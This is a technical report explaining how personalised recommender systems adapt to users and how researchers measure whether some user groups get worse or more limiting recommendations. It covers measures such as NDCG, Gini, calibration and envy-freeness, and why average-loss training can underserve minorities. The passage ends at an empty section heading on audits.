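# Fairness of Personalised Recommendation Across User Groups

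## How a recommender adapts to a person, and what unequal service means

A recommender chooses and orders items, such as films, songs, posts, jobs or advertisements, for a particular user. Streaming services, shops, social networks and job sites use recommenders because their catalogues hold far more than anyone could look through. Unlike a bestseller list, a recommender gives different people different lists, based on what each person has watched, bought, read or said, and on the same kinds of information about everyone else.

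How well a service can guess one person's tastes depends on other people's data, which raises a question of fairness because some people resemble the rest of the user base much more than others do. Researchers therefore compare user groups, meaning users who share an attribute such as gender, age or country, or a behaviour such as low activity or unusual taste. They ask whether some groups get worse or more limiting recommendations, and whether adapting more closely to each individual shrinks or widens the difference.

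### From a click to a ranked list

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the basics with a fictitious film viewer named Joe. If Joe has just joined a film service and plays his first film, the service logs the play, how long he watched, and any rating or thumbs-up he gives. Ratings and thumbs are explicit feedback. Purchases, searches, viewing time and mouse movements are implicit feedback, which services collect much more of because most people rate very little.

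The service uses this log to build a preference profile, a record of Joe's tastes that may be a history of actions, a learned list of numbers or a description in words. It uses the profile to score each film, then shows Joe the highest-scoring films in order. Whether or not Joe plays one, the log grows, the profile changes and the next day's list is different. This is preference-conditioned adaptation, meaning that the recommendations change with the profile. Joe's reactions also become training data for the next version of the system, which creates a feedback loop.

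PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the social network X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, so anyone can inspect its version of this process. According to X's documentation, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from across the network. A model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and a weighted combination of those probabilities is the post's final score. X chooses which reactions count by setting the weights, and different weights would produce a different feed from the same predictions.

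### Four forms of preference profile

One early approach looks for users with similar tastes. *GroupLens* (1994) applied it to online discussion groups. Readers rated articles, and servers predicted each reader's score for new ones on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. Suppose Joe likes three films, and the system finds three other viewers who liked them too. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends that film first. Two liked *Dune*, so it comes next. This method, called collaborative filtering, is appealing because nobody has to describe the films. But it is of little use to people whose favourites few others share, or to new users.

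Matrix factorisation replaces the search for neighbours with learned factors. Picture a table with a row for every user, a column for every film and a rating in a small fraction of the cells. The method gives each user and each film a short list of numbers (Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100) and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies the user's numbers by the film's, pair by pair, and adds up the results:

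predicted rating of film *i* by user *u* = **q**ᵢ · **p**ᵤ

Here **p**ᵤ is the user's list and **q**ᵢ is the film's. A fuller version first adjusts for some films being better liked and some viewers being harsher. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than other people, so the prediction before considering his taste is 3.9 stars. With two invented factors, action and romance, Joe might have the numbers (1.0, −0.5) and *Titanic* (0.2, 0.8). Their product is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which lowers the prediction to 3.7 stars.

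The factors in a real model have no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each one tracks. When Koren and colleagues factorised Netflix's ratings, the strongest factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other. Ratings alone produced an axis that partly follows gender, so deleting the gender field from a database does little. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, note that researchers widely reject this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", because other data contain the same information.

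In their basic forms, both methods ignore the order in which Joe watched things. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can use that order. It treats a viewing history somewhat like a sentence, weighs each event against the others, and predicts what comes next. If Joe watched war films all year and then four cartoons this week, the cartoons may be a better guide to what he wants tonight. *PinFM* (2025) describes a transformer that Pinterest engineers train on activity sequences from several applications and then adapt to particular uses. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Yesu Feng described a similar shared model at Netflix, whose basic unit is the interaction event and whose improvements should spread to many parts of the service. A systematic error about some group of viewers would presumably spread the same way.

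The newest form is a text description given to a language model. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) converts a Netflix member's history and context, such as country and device, into text, which a language model uses to score every title in the catalogue. To shorten the text, it keeps full detail for long plays and thumbs-up, drops very short plays, condenses binges to a line, and briefly summarises or omits older history. This cut the input from about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 1,700 with negligible loss of ranking quality. The model also needed training on Netflix's data, because off-the-shelf language models recommend globally popular titles too often and personalise weakly. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker raised the company's core metric by 0.006%. That is statistically significant at Netflix's scale, but an average gain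 this small is compatible with a loss for some groups of members.

Joe can also read a description in words and object to it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, the system checks each one against events in the user's own history, and the user can delete or add entries. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. Edits override anything the system infers later, but to be of much use they must also reach the stage that picks candidates. If Joe deletes "war films" and adds "jazz documentaries", the system starts fetching jazz documentaries before he has watched one. In a randomised test that removed components one after another, removing this fetching step lowered same-day delivery of newly added interests by 13.7 percentage points.

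### Behaviour is not the same as wishes

Apart from such edits and the occasional rating, all these profiles are based on what people do, which is an unreliable guide to what they want. Joe may fall asleep twenty minutes into a three-hour film, and the log will still show a complete play.

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) studies YouTube Shorts, where watch time is especially hard to interpret because videos keep coming. The same watch time can mean enjoyment, passive viewing or inattention. Total watch time also favours long videos, while the share of a video watched favours short ones. The paper's model has two parts. The first predicts a viewer's reactions from factors unrelated to the match between viewer and video, namely the video's length, the session, and the viewer's general tendency to react. The second explains the remainder, which the system treats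 as evidence of preference. In live tests this raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, so the raw signals had been missing some information about what viewers enjoy. Adjusting for general tendency could also matter for groups. If older viewers rarely press "like" on anything, a system without this adjustment would underestimate how much they enjoy what they watch.

Platforms have long known that their signals mislead. YouTube switched its main target from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012, and *Agentic AI* (2026) gives as one explanation that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Watching is harder to fake, but even a perfect record of what people choose in the moment would not settle what they want, since people regularly choose things they later regret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models such users mathematically. In the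 model, some users have long sessions but get very little out of them, and a platform can raise engagement steadily until they abruptly quit. Whether more engagement leaves users better off depends on which way the content is changing. The model shows that these outcomes are possible but does not estimate how often they occur.

Asking people what they like is not enough, partly because few of them answer and partly because their answers are incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated preferences of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among those they had named, but the stated preferences missed much of the wider variation in their reading.

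Another flaw of clicks, and the most important one for comparing groups, is that people can only click on what they see. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that a click record can make a service look satisfactory even when one user would prefer the list another user is getting.

### What a group can complain about

A recommender can be unfair to more than one party. On a music service, listeners want songs they will enjoy and artists want an audience. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) points out that a service that keeps promoting established acts may be unfair to less popular ones. Researchers call fairness to artists, authors and sellers provider fairness, and fairness to the people who receive recommendations consumer fairness. A job-seeker can be in either role, as a consumer when a site suggests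 vacancies and as a provider when a recruiter searches for candidates. This report covers only consumer fairness.

The simplest complaint is about accuracy. If six of the ten films on Joe's list suit him, and viewers in some smaller country get three out of ten, the service works better for people like Joe. The quality gap is the difference in average quality between two groups. It can leave out the extra work one group has to do to get the same quality. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a disabled traveller who has to set up special filters before a hotel recommender offers any usable rooms, while other travellers don't need to set up anything.

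A group can also complain that its recommendations differ in a way that limits its opportunities. American estate agents used to steer minority buyers towards certain neighbourhoods, and a property recommender could do the same without anyone intending it. A job site might show some groups mainly lower-paid work, or suggest careers along traditional gender lines. Accuracy scores can fail to reveal this. Suppose a film service recommends ten films to each user, mostly romances to women and mostly war and crime films to men. Each group plays four of the ten on average, so by this measure the service treats them equally well. Suppose also that a quarter of the women would have enjoyed *Saving Private Ryan* more than anything on their lists. They were never shown it, so they never clicked on it, and the score stays equal. Their plays of the romances are even logged as evidence that the lists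 were right. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes more generally that a recommender can be equally effective across groups while showing them different items, which may perpetuate stereotypes.

It is less clear whether the film service has done anything wrong. Recommenders are meant to give people different lists, and under one old principle of fair distribution, goods should go to whoever benefits most from them. If women do prefer romances on average, equal lists would serve many of them badly. But the service cannot tell from its log how much of the difference comes from taste and how much from what it chose to show. The stakes are fairly low for films, but the defence from taste is much weaker for housing and jobs, because access to the opportunity is what matters and the US Fair Housing Act forbids steering outright. Research papers often skip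 this argument. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear which moral claim they were addressing.

The remaining complaint is that recommendations harm the people who get them. A teenager with an eating disorder may watch every dieting video a feed offers. Those recommendations are accurate by the usual measures, and they need not deny the teenager any opportunity that others get. Fitting recommendations more closely to past behaviour can make this harm worse, though it would probably help a viewer whose tastes the service has misjudged.

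## How the quality of recommendations is measured for groups of users

To compare groups, researchers score the list each user gets and then combine the scores. Both steps involve choices that can make the same service look fair or unfair.

### Scoring one list

Most tests use old data. Researchers hide part of each user's history, train the recommender on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear in its recommendations. The simplest score is precision, the share of recommended items that the user wanted. Precision ignores order, so a list with the right film at the top scores the same as one with that film in tenth place.

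NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items the user wanted stand nearer the top. A wanted item at rank *r* earns a credit of 1 / log₂(*r* + 1), and an unwanted one earns nothing. The first five ranks are therefore worth 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387. Suppose a service recommends ten films to Joe, and the two he wanted are at ranks 1 and 4. The best possible list would have them at ranks 1 and 2, so

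NDCG = (1 + 0.431) / (1 + 0.631) = 0.877

Dividing by the best possible total puts users on the same scale whether they have two hidden films or eight. Researchers usually count only the first ten or twenty places, because a screen has little room for more. The average scores in the studies below are much lower than Joe's, ranging from about 0.01 to 0.46.

### The gap, the worst-served group and levelling down

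For example, a film service might have 900 users in one country, whose recommendation lists have an average quality score of 0.40, and 100 users in another, whose lists average 0.20. The average over all 1,000 users is 0.38, close to the larger group's score. The quality gap between the two groups is 0.20. Worst-group quality, the average for the group with the lowest score, is also 0.20, by coincidence.

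The engineers try an update that raises the large group's score to 0.42 and lowers the small group's to 0.15. The overall average rises to 0.393, so a company that watches only the average would release the update, even though the gap between the groups has widened to 0.27. The table adds three other possible updates.

| Outcome | 900 users | 100 users | Average | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
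| Before any update | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.380 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Large group gains, small group loses | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.393 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Both groups end at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both groups gain | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.472 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Small group gains, large group loses a little | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.381 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If updates are ranked only by the gap between the groups, the one that leaves everyone at 0.20 comes first and the one that benefits both groups comes last. The first update is an example of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

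*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that machine learning researchers adopted strict egalitarianism, the view that justice is only a matter of equality, largely by default, and that enforcing it causes avoidable harm. Philosophers commonly object that a strict egalitarian would have to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where people do unequally well. Egalitarians can reply that the equal world is better in one respect, equality, but still worse overall. The objection then depends on the claim that a change that is better for nobody cannot be better in any respect, and its critics question what "better in a respect" means. The dispute hardly matters for a film service, since almost nobody would defend giving 900 people worse films just to reduce the measured gap between groups.

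Worst-group quality is harder to game. It follows an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. But it is 0.20 both before the update and after levelling down, so this measure alone gives no reason to avoid the levelling. Researchers therefore need to report the overall average with it. Reporting both groups' averages and sizes is better still, because readers can calculate every other number in the table from them.

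### Unequal service inside a group

Group averages can also hide differences among the members. Suppose everyone in one group gets recommendations that score 0.40, while in another group half the users get 0.80 and the other half get 0. Both groups average 0.40, so the gap between them is zero. Variance across users, the average squared distance between each user's score and the overall mean, does reflect the uneven scores in the second group. Researchers usually report its square root, the standard deviation, or the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini index is 0 when every user has the same score and approaches 1 when a few users have nearly all of the total score.

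Theresia Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives an example in which a group of 11 users had an average NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 had 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037, close to perfect equality, when computed from the two group averages, but 0.446 when computed from the 912 individual scores.

*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared measures of fairness between groups of users with measures of fairness between individuals. Four small open language models each recommended ten items per user, using film ratings (620 test users), job applications (523) and music listening records (16,611). Each model ran once with only the user's history and once with three personal attributes added, for a total of eight runs per dataset. Adding the attributes changed little, except for one model on the music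 data. To measure fairness between groups, the study grouped users by these attributes, both one at a time and in combination.

The researchers looked most closely at GLM-4-9B, one of the better models, and found that recommendation quality was always less equal across individuals than across groups. On the film data, its Gini index was 0.130 across twelve groups that combined gender, age and occupation, and 0.705 across individuals. On the music data, the figures were 0.162 and 0.462. Most of the inequality was within the groups, however the researchers defined them, and two conventional recommenders gave similar results.

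The Gini figures for individual users probably overstate how unequally the model serves them. On the film data, GLM-4-9B found at least one wanted film for only 37.7% of users. The other 62.3% scored zero, which alone puts the Gini index at 0.62 or higher. But a user with only a few hidden films can score zero by chance, even if the model predicts their taste fairly well. The index therefore combines real differences in service with noise from a short test, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

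A service can do well for women on average and for older people on average, and still fail older women, so it is useful to measure quality for groups that combine several attributes. Rampisela and colleagues found that fairness got worse with each attribute they added to the grouping, but the groups also got much smaller, which makes their averages less reliable. In the film data, the largest combined group was 279 working men aged 25 to 49, and the smallest was two non-working women aged 50 or over. Users' NDCG scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, so chance alone would typically move the average for the two women by about 0.23, which is as large as the average NDCG for the whole dataset. It would move the average for the 279 men by about 0.02. In the music data, three groups had only one member each.

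When researchers divide the same users into more and smaller groups, the gap between the best and worst group averages tends to grow even if the service is equally good for everyone. Some of the worsening must come from this effect, but the study does not report how much. The larger gap is still a reason to collect more data on small groups, since ignoring them would leave any real failure in place.

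Many services do not know their users' gender or age, so it would help if a measure of inequality between individuals could replace one between groups. To test this, the researchers used each measure to rank the eight runs from fairest to least fair. No individual measure consistently gave the same ranking as any group measure. In each of the three datasets, however, the Gini index ranked the same run fairest for individuals and for combined groups, which might be enough for a company that only has to choose a model.

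### Independence, and why it can conflict with equal quality

All these measures compare the quality of the lists, so they address the complaint about accuracy. They cannot detect that a job site recommends differently paid jobs to men and women if both groups are equally likely to click on their recommendations. To address that problem, researchers use independence, which requires that recommendations or predicted scores not vary with a sensitive attribute. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a version for predicted ratings that requires the predictions for two groups to have the same average and spread.

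A common measure of how far a system departs from independence is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For any score *s*, let F_A(*s*) be the share of group A's predictions at or below *s*, and F_B(*s*) the same share for group B. The distance is the largest difference between the two shares at any score:

KS = max over *s* of |F_A(*s*) − F_B(*s*)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between two groups' cumulative distributions. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that it can register differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose a system predicts three stars for everything in group A, while in group B half the predictions are one star and half are five. Both groups average three stars, but the share of predictions at or below one star is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the statistic is 0.5. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender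 Systems* (2022), which compares correction methods, reports the statistic alongside a gap between groups.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of zero between two groups' predicted ratings does not rule out steering the groups towards different items. Vassøy and Langseth distinguish global measures, which pool the predictions for all items, from local ones, which compare groups item by item. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is usually a global measure. If a system predicts four stars for romances and two for war films for women, and the reverse for men, the two groups' pooled predictions can be identical even though their recommendation lists share no items. Checking for steering therefore requires comparing which items each group is recommended.

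Requiring recommendation lists to be independent of a user's group can conflict with equal quality when the groups' tastes differ. For example, a service might give each user a list of either war films or romances. In the large group, 80% of the 900 users want war films, compared with 30% of the 100 users in the small group. If the service knows every user's taste, it can give everyone the list they want. Quality is then perfect for both groups, but the lists depend on the group.

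Independence requires both groups to get war films at the same rate. The most people get the right list when that rate is 80%, the share of the large group that wants war films. Everyone in the large group can still get the right list, but only 30% of the small group want war films, so half its members get the wrong one. This satisfies independence but creates a quality gap of 0.5. A rate of 55% would satisfy independence and give both groups equal quality, but a quarter of each group would get the wrong list, which is levelling down compared with giving people what they wanted.

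This loss seems too great for film recommendations, but many people would accept some of it for jobs and housing, where differences in taste are a weaker justification for unequal results.

### Calibration

Calibration compares a user's recommendations with that same user's history, so it does not involve a sensitive attribute. The idea comes from a 2018 paper by Harald Steck. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys 53 papers on the subject and repeats Steck's example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and who should therefore get about 70% romances and 30% action films. Ordinary recommenders often fall short of this. A system that fills each place on the list with its safest guess will recommend only romances if romance is the safest guess every time.

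Most studies measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p*(*g*) is the share of genre *g* in the user's history and *q*(*g*) its share in the list, then

KL = Σ *p*(*g*) · ln( *p*(*g*) / *q*(*g*) )

where the sum runs over all genres. For a list with 70% romance and 30% action the divergence is 0. With 90% romance and 10% action it is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154

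A list with 50% of each genre is off by the same amount in the other direction but scores only 0.082. The formula therefore penalises underrepresenting a smaller interest more than overrepresenting it, which suits its purpose. A list with no action films would make the formula divide by zero, so researchers usually mix 1% of the user's history into the list's genre shares first. The all-romance list then scores 1.134.

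One can compare groups by averaging this divergence over each group's members. A higher average for one group would mean that the service more often underrepresents part of what that group's members like. This might not show up in NDCG at all if the remaining recommendations get clicks. Unlike independence, calibration allows two groups to get different lists if their histories differ.

Calibration also has weaknesses. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old interests may no longer matter, that a user with a single interest gets a list with no variety, and that improving calibration can reduce accuracy. Some researchers calibrate to the popularity of a user's past choices instead of their genre. The widely used formula is not a settled choice either. In a benchmark of 57 distance measures on film data, four little-known ones consistently did best. For group fairness, the most serious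 weakness is that a user's history may be a product of unequal treatment. If a service has shown women almost nothing but romances, their histories will consist mostly of romances, and another list of romances will count as well calibrated.

### Envy-freeness

A recommender is envy-free if no user would prefer another user's recommendations to their own. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, define this with a small tolerance ε. For Joe and any other viewer, say Ann, the condition is

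value to Joe of Ann's list ≤ value to Joe of his own list + ε

This test allows men and women to get entirely different lists, as long as nobody would be better off with someone else's. Measuring the quality gap requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, but this test only compares how well different lists suit the same person. An ideal recommender always passes, because if everyone gets their own best possible list, nobody else's can be better for them.

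Requiring equal recommendation quality for all users can conflict with giving each user the best recommendations, because some people are easier to please than others. Do and colleagues measured this conflict using music data from about 1,900 Last.fm users and film ratings from 2,000 MovieLens users. Since nobody rates everything, they used a model to fill in the missing preferences and treated the result as the truth. They then compared the best possible recommendations with recommendations chosen under a penalty for unequal satisfaction. On Last.fm, the penalty reduced total satisfaction from 1,726 to 1,552, about 10%, and made 61% of users envious, meaning that they preferred someone else's list by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MovieLens, total satisfaction fell from 1,761 to 1,671, and 13% of users were envious. Nobody was envious under the best possible recommendations. The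 sizes of these effects depend on simulated preferences, but the conflict follows from the definitions.

A recommender can be envy-free and still serve its users badly. In another experiment, the researchers gave a recommender only one learned factor, which was too few to tell users apart. Everyone got the same popular items, so nobody envied anyone else's list. At least in this simulation, envy appeared when the system had enough factors to personalise somewhat, then declined as it had enough to do so well, so closer personalisation reduced the unfairness that partial personalisation had introduced.

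The envy test also compares whole lists. If a woman would love *Saving Private Ryan* but dislike the other nine films on a man's list, she would not want to swap lists with him. She would therefore not count as envious, even though the service failed to recommend a film she would love.

Testing for envy requires knowing how users would react to films that the service would never show them, and past data doesn't contain those reactions. Do and colleagues therefore propose a live audit, which occasionally gives a user a recommendation meant for somebody else and records the reaction. The audit drops a comparison once the other person's recommendations are clearly no better, and returns to the user's own recommendations whenever the experiment risks making the service noticeably worse. Comparing every pair of users would take far too long, so the audit uses a sample. With the settings in their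 main experiment, 41 users and 75 other people's recommendations were enough, whatever the size of the service.

However, the sample supports only a looser guarantee. If the audit finds no envy, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of users would each prefer no more than a tenth of other people's lists to their own by more than 0.05. This guarantee can hold even if every member of a small minority is envious. In the earlier example, the 100 badly served users make up exactly the tenth of users that the guarantee leaves out.

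None of the methods described so far measures whether recommendations harm users. A feed of dieting videos for a teenager with an eating disorder can score well on NDCG, calibration and envy-freeness. To detect this harm, researchers would need information about the person's health or what they would want on reflection, which a viewing log does not contain.

### Fairness scores that mislead

More than 30 fairness measures for recommenders are in use, and some are unreliable because of how they are calculated. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise the faults they found in earlier work, much of it on fairness to the recommended items. Some formulas divide by zero and return no score. Others have a scale whose ends no recommender can reach. For example, if 0 is the fairest score on a scale from 0 to 1 but scores can only fall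 between 0.3 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling when it is towards the bad end of the possible range. Rampisela's thesis mentions two measures that both nominally run from 0 (fairest) to 1. The same systems scored between 0 and 0.04 on one and between 0.6 and 1 on the other, which makes them look almost perfectly fair by the first measure and rather unfair by the second.

*Stairway to Fairness* reports an extreme case in which one measure, generalised cross-entropy, was 0.028 for GLM-4-9B on the film data and 659.8 for another model, Ministral-8B. The formula effectively divides by each group's share of total quality, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. With these settings, one group with an average of zero is enough to produce a score of about 660, which can happen by chance when a group has only two members.

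Philosophers and computer scientists usually define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) found that existing measures accounted for either the similarity of users or the quality of their recommendations, but never both. The paper proposed Pairwise User unFairness, which multiplies the similarity of two users' histories by the difference in the quality of their recommendation lists, then averages the products over all pairs of users. If Joe's list has a quality of 0.6 and Ann's 0.2, the product is 0.36 when their similarity is 0.9, and 0.04 when it is 0.1.

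The researchers tried the measures on one music, one video and two film datasets, with seven conventional recommenders. They also ran an artificial test in which every user started with as many wanted items as possible. They then replaced the lists of 10% of users at a time with worthless ones, until nobody had anything useful. They reasoned that unfairness should be greatest halfway, when half the users are well served and half get nothing useful, and should disappear by the end. Their own measure and the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini index and the share of envious users kept rising as overall quality fell. UF, which checks whether similar users get similar items, and the average of each user's strongest envy both barely changed.

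This result is good evidence against the two measures that barely changed. It is weaker evidence against the Gini index, because the test assumes that absolute differences matter, while the Gini index measures shares of the total quality. When nine in ten users have worthless lists, the remaining tenth have all the quality, and it is reasonable to call that more unequal than when half the users have worthless lists.

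The study's results for real recommenders show that fairness measures can disagree about which system is fairest. On the video data, the most accurate recommender had an average NDCG of 0.0381 and the least accurate 0.0091. By standard deviation, the least accurate was the fairest of the seven (0.054, against 0.119 for the most accurate), and the new pairwise measure also ranked it first. It scored well because it served nearly all users equally badly. Anyone who chose a system by standard deviation here would have accepted worse recommendations in exchange for equality without noticing. The Gini index ranked the most accurate recommender first (0.912) and the least accurate last (0.973). The new measure also has the compressed scale that its inventors criticise in others, at least on this dataset, where no recommender scored above 0.0003.

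### What tests on old data leave out

Every test on logged data counts an item as unwanted if the user has no recorded reaction to it, whichever measure researchers use. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) explains that the user never saw many of these items, or never got round to rating them. A recommender gets no credit for suggesting one that the user would like, which gives an advantage to systems that stick to popular items.

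Incomplete logs can show a gap in quality where none exists. Suppose Joe and Ann each want five films, and the service recommends exactly those five to each of them. Joe's log contains every film except the one ranked third, because the service has been showing him this kind of film for years. Ann's log contains only the film ranked third, because the service never showed her the others. Both lists are perfect, but when they are scored against the logs, Joe's NDCG is 0.956 and Ann's is 0.5.

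The error can also make a recommender look better than it is. If a service has only ever shown Ann popular films, her log contains only popular films, and a recommender that offers more of them will score well. The films she would have liked better are not in the test. So the measured difference between two groups may be too large or too small, depending on what the service used to show each of them. If it had shown both groups an equally random selection, the effects of the missing data would largely cancel out in the comparison. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) stresses that in practice the missing data are not random, because they depend on what the system displayed and how people behaved.

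These errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, Tian (2020) simulated users whose true preferences were known, then deleted part of the data to mimic the gaps in real logs. In some cases, a recommender that offered only the most popular items scored higher than a perfect personalised one. Researchers who trusted such a test would conclude that personalisation does not help, which would most disadvantage users whose tastes differ from the majority's.

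One partial remedy is to use the rare datasets in which people rated nearly everything, and compare the results with those from a thinned-out log. Another is to pool the top recommendations of several systems and have a person or a language model judge the unrated ones, though good items outside the pool still go unjudged. Neither remedy measures how people would respond to the recommendations in everyday use. Live experiments can, but they need the cooperation of the company that runs the service, and most research on the fairness of recommenders still relies on data that has already been collected.

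## Why training for the average user serves some groups worse

An average can hide a small group's poor results when researchers evaluate a recommender. An average also steers what the recommender learns in the first place. Most models come from average-loss training, which means fitting a model so that its mean error over all the data is as small as possible. For matrix factorisation, training looks for the users' and films' numbers that minimise

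mean error = (1/*N*) · Σ (*r*ᵤᵢ − **q**ᵢ · **p**ᵤ)²

where *r*ᵤᵢ is what the log records for user *u* and film *i*, and *N* is the number of user–film pairs. If a model could fit everyone perfectly, it wouldn't matter that large groups dominate this sum. But a model with, say, 50 numbers per user has a limited capacity to represent differences in taste. Training uses that capacity wherever it removes the most error, which is usually where most of the data is.

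### An example with 100 viewers

Suppose a small film service has four war films, four musicals and 100 viewers. Ninety viewers like all the war films and no musicals, and the other ten like all the musicals and no war films. For each viewer and film, the log has a 1 if the viewer likes the film and a 0 otherwise. Of the 800 entries, 360 are 1s from the majority and 40 are 1s from the minority.

A one-factor model gives each viewer one number and each film one number, and multiplies the two to make a prediction. The mean error is lowest when the 90 viewers and the war films have the number 1, and the ten viewers and the musicals have 0. The model then reproduces the majority's tastes exactly. For the ten, it predicts 0 for all eight films, so it captures nothing of what they like. If the service breaks ties by popularity, it recommends war films to them.

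A model with two factors can assign the numbers (1, 0) to the 90 viewers and the war films, and (0, 1) to the ten viewers and the musicals. Every prediction is now correct. Because the second factor lets the model distinguish between the two groups, the ten viewers' list goes from useless to perfect without making anyone else's worse.

The table adds two other models. The group columns give total squared error.

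| Model | Error for the 90 | Error for the 10 | Mean error | What the ten get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictions for everyone | 7.2 | 64.8 | 0.090 | War films |
| One factor, lowest mean error | 0 | 40 | 0.050 | War films |
| One factor, other numbers | 3.6 | 41.2 | 0.056 | Musicals |
| Two factors | 0 | 0 | 0 | Musicals |

If a service treats all viewers alike, its most accurate predictions are 0.9 for war films and 0.1 for musicals, the shares of viewers who like them. A one-factor model, which multiplies a viewer's number by a film's number, can instead rank everybody's favourites first. Suppose it assigns 1 to the majority and to war films, −0.3 to the ten viewers who prefer musicals, and −0.1 to musicals. Its predictions for the ten are then −0.3 for war films and 0.03 for musicals. Training would reject this model because its mean error is slightly higher than the lowest a one-factor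 model can reach. So the ten lose out partly because the model has too little capacity and partly because training rewards accurate numbers on average rather than a good list for each viewer. This solution would fail with a third group whose tastes differ from both, since a one-factor model can rank films only in one order or its exact reverse.

Giving the model more capacity does not necessarily help the minority. If half of the 90 liked only two of the war films and the other half liked only the other two, each half would account for 90 likes, against 40 for the ten musical fans. A two-factor model would then use both factors on the majority, and fitting the ten would take a third. A group's influence on the model depends on how much of the log it produces, not strictly on how many people it contains. If the service had 40 musicals and the ten liked them all, they would account for 400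 likes, and a one-factor model would fit them instead of the 90. This dependence on activity is one reason to expect worse recommendations for people who use a service less.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a service uses only the factors whose singular value (the square root of the squared error the factor would remove) is above a fixed limit. In the original example, the singular values are 19.0 for the majority's factor and 6.3 for the minority's. If the limit is between the two, the service uses only the majority's factor and recommends the majority's favourites to the minority. The paper obtains similar results for the more realistic case of groups whose tastes overlap.

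Adding more factors does not help if the log has no data on what the minority likes. Suppose the service has never shown the ten viewers a musical. The simplest model that fits the log then predicts that nobody likes musicals, however many factors the engineers allow. Fedorova and colleagues give examples in which this happens when only two entries out of 100 are missing. Closer adaptation therefore helps a minority when the model can represent the minority's tastes and has the data to learn them.

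### What real factors capture

Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, measured how many factors a model needs to represent different artists, using listening data from 1,867 Last.fm users and 1,529 artists. They used principal component analysis, which finds factors in order of how much error each one removes. Halving the error in reproducing who listens to an artist took 78 factors on average for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For one singer, Claudia Leitte, it took more than 1,000 factors to bring the error below 20%. The paper is about fairness to artists, but their listeners are affected too, because a model that barely represents Leitte cannot predict well who else might enjoy her.

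The model also wasted some of the capacity it used for popular artists. Liu and colleagues found that the leading factors often specialise in a single popular artist. Such a factor greatly reduces the error because it reproduces the recorded plays almost perfectly, but it doesn't help predict which other listeners would like that artist.

A model can also learn the interest that a minority shares but miss the other things its members like. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which each minority user liked a minority topic and one majority topic equally. A recommender with perfect knowledge of their tastes would have drawn about 45% of the items in their two-item lists from the minority topic. The trained model drew over 99% from it and never recommended one item from each topic, although 30% of the ideal lists would have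 been mixed. The cause, according to the paper, is that the model represents each user with a single set of numbers, which cannot be close to two distant topics at once. On a film service where Bollywood musicals are the minority taste, someone who likes both musicals and war films would get only the musicals.

### Audits by gender, age and country

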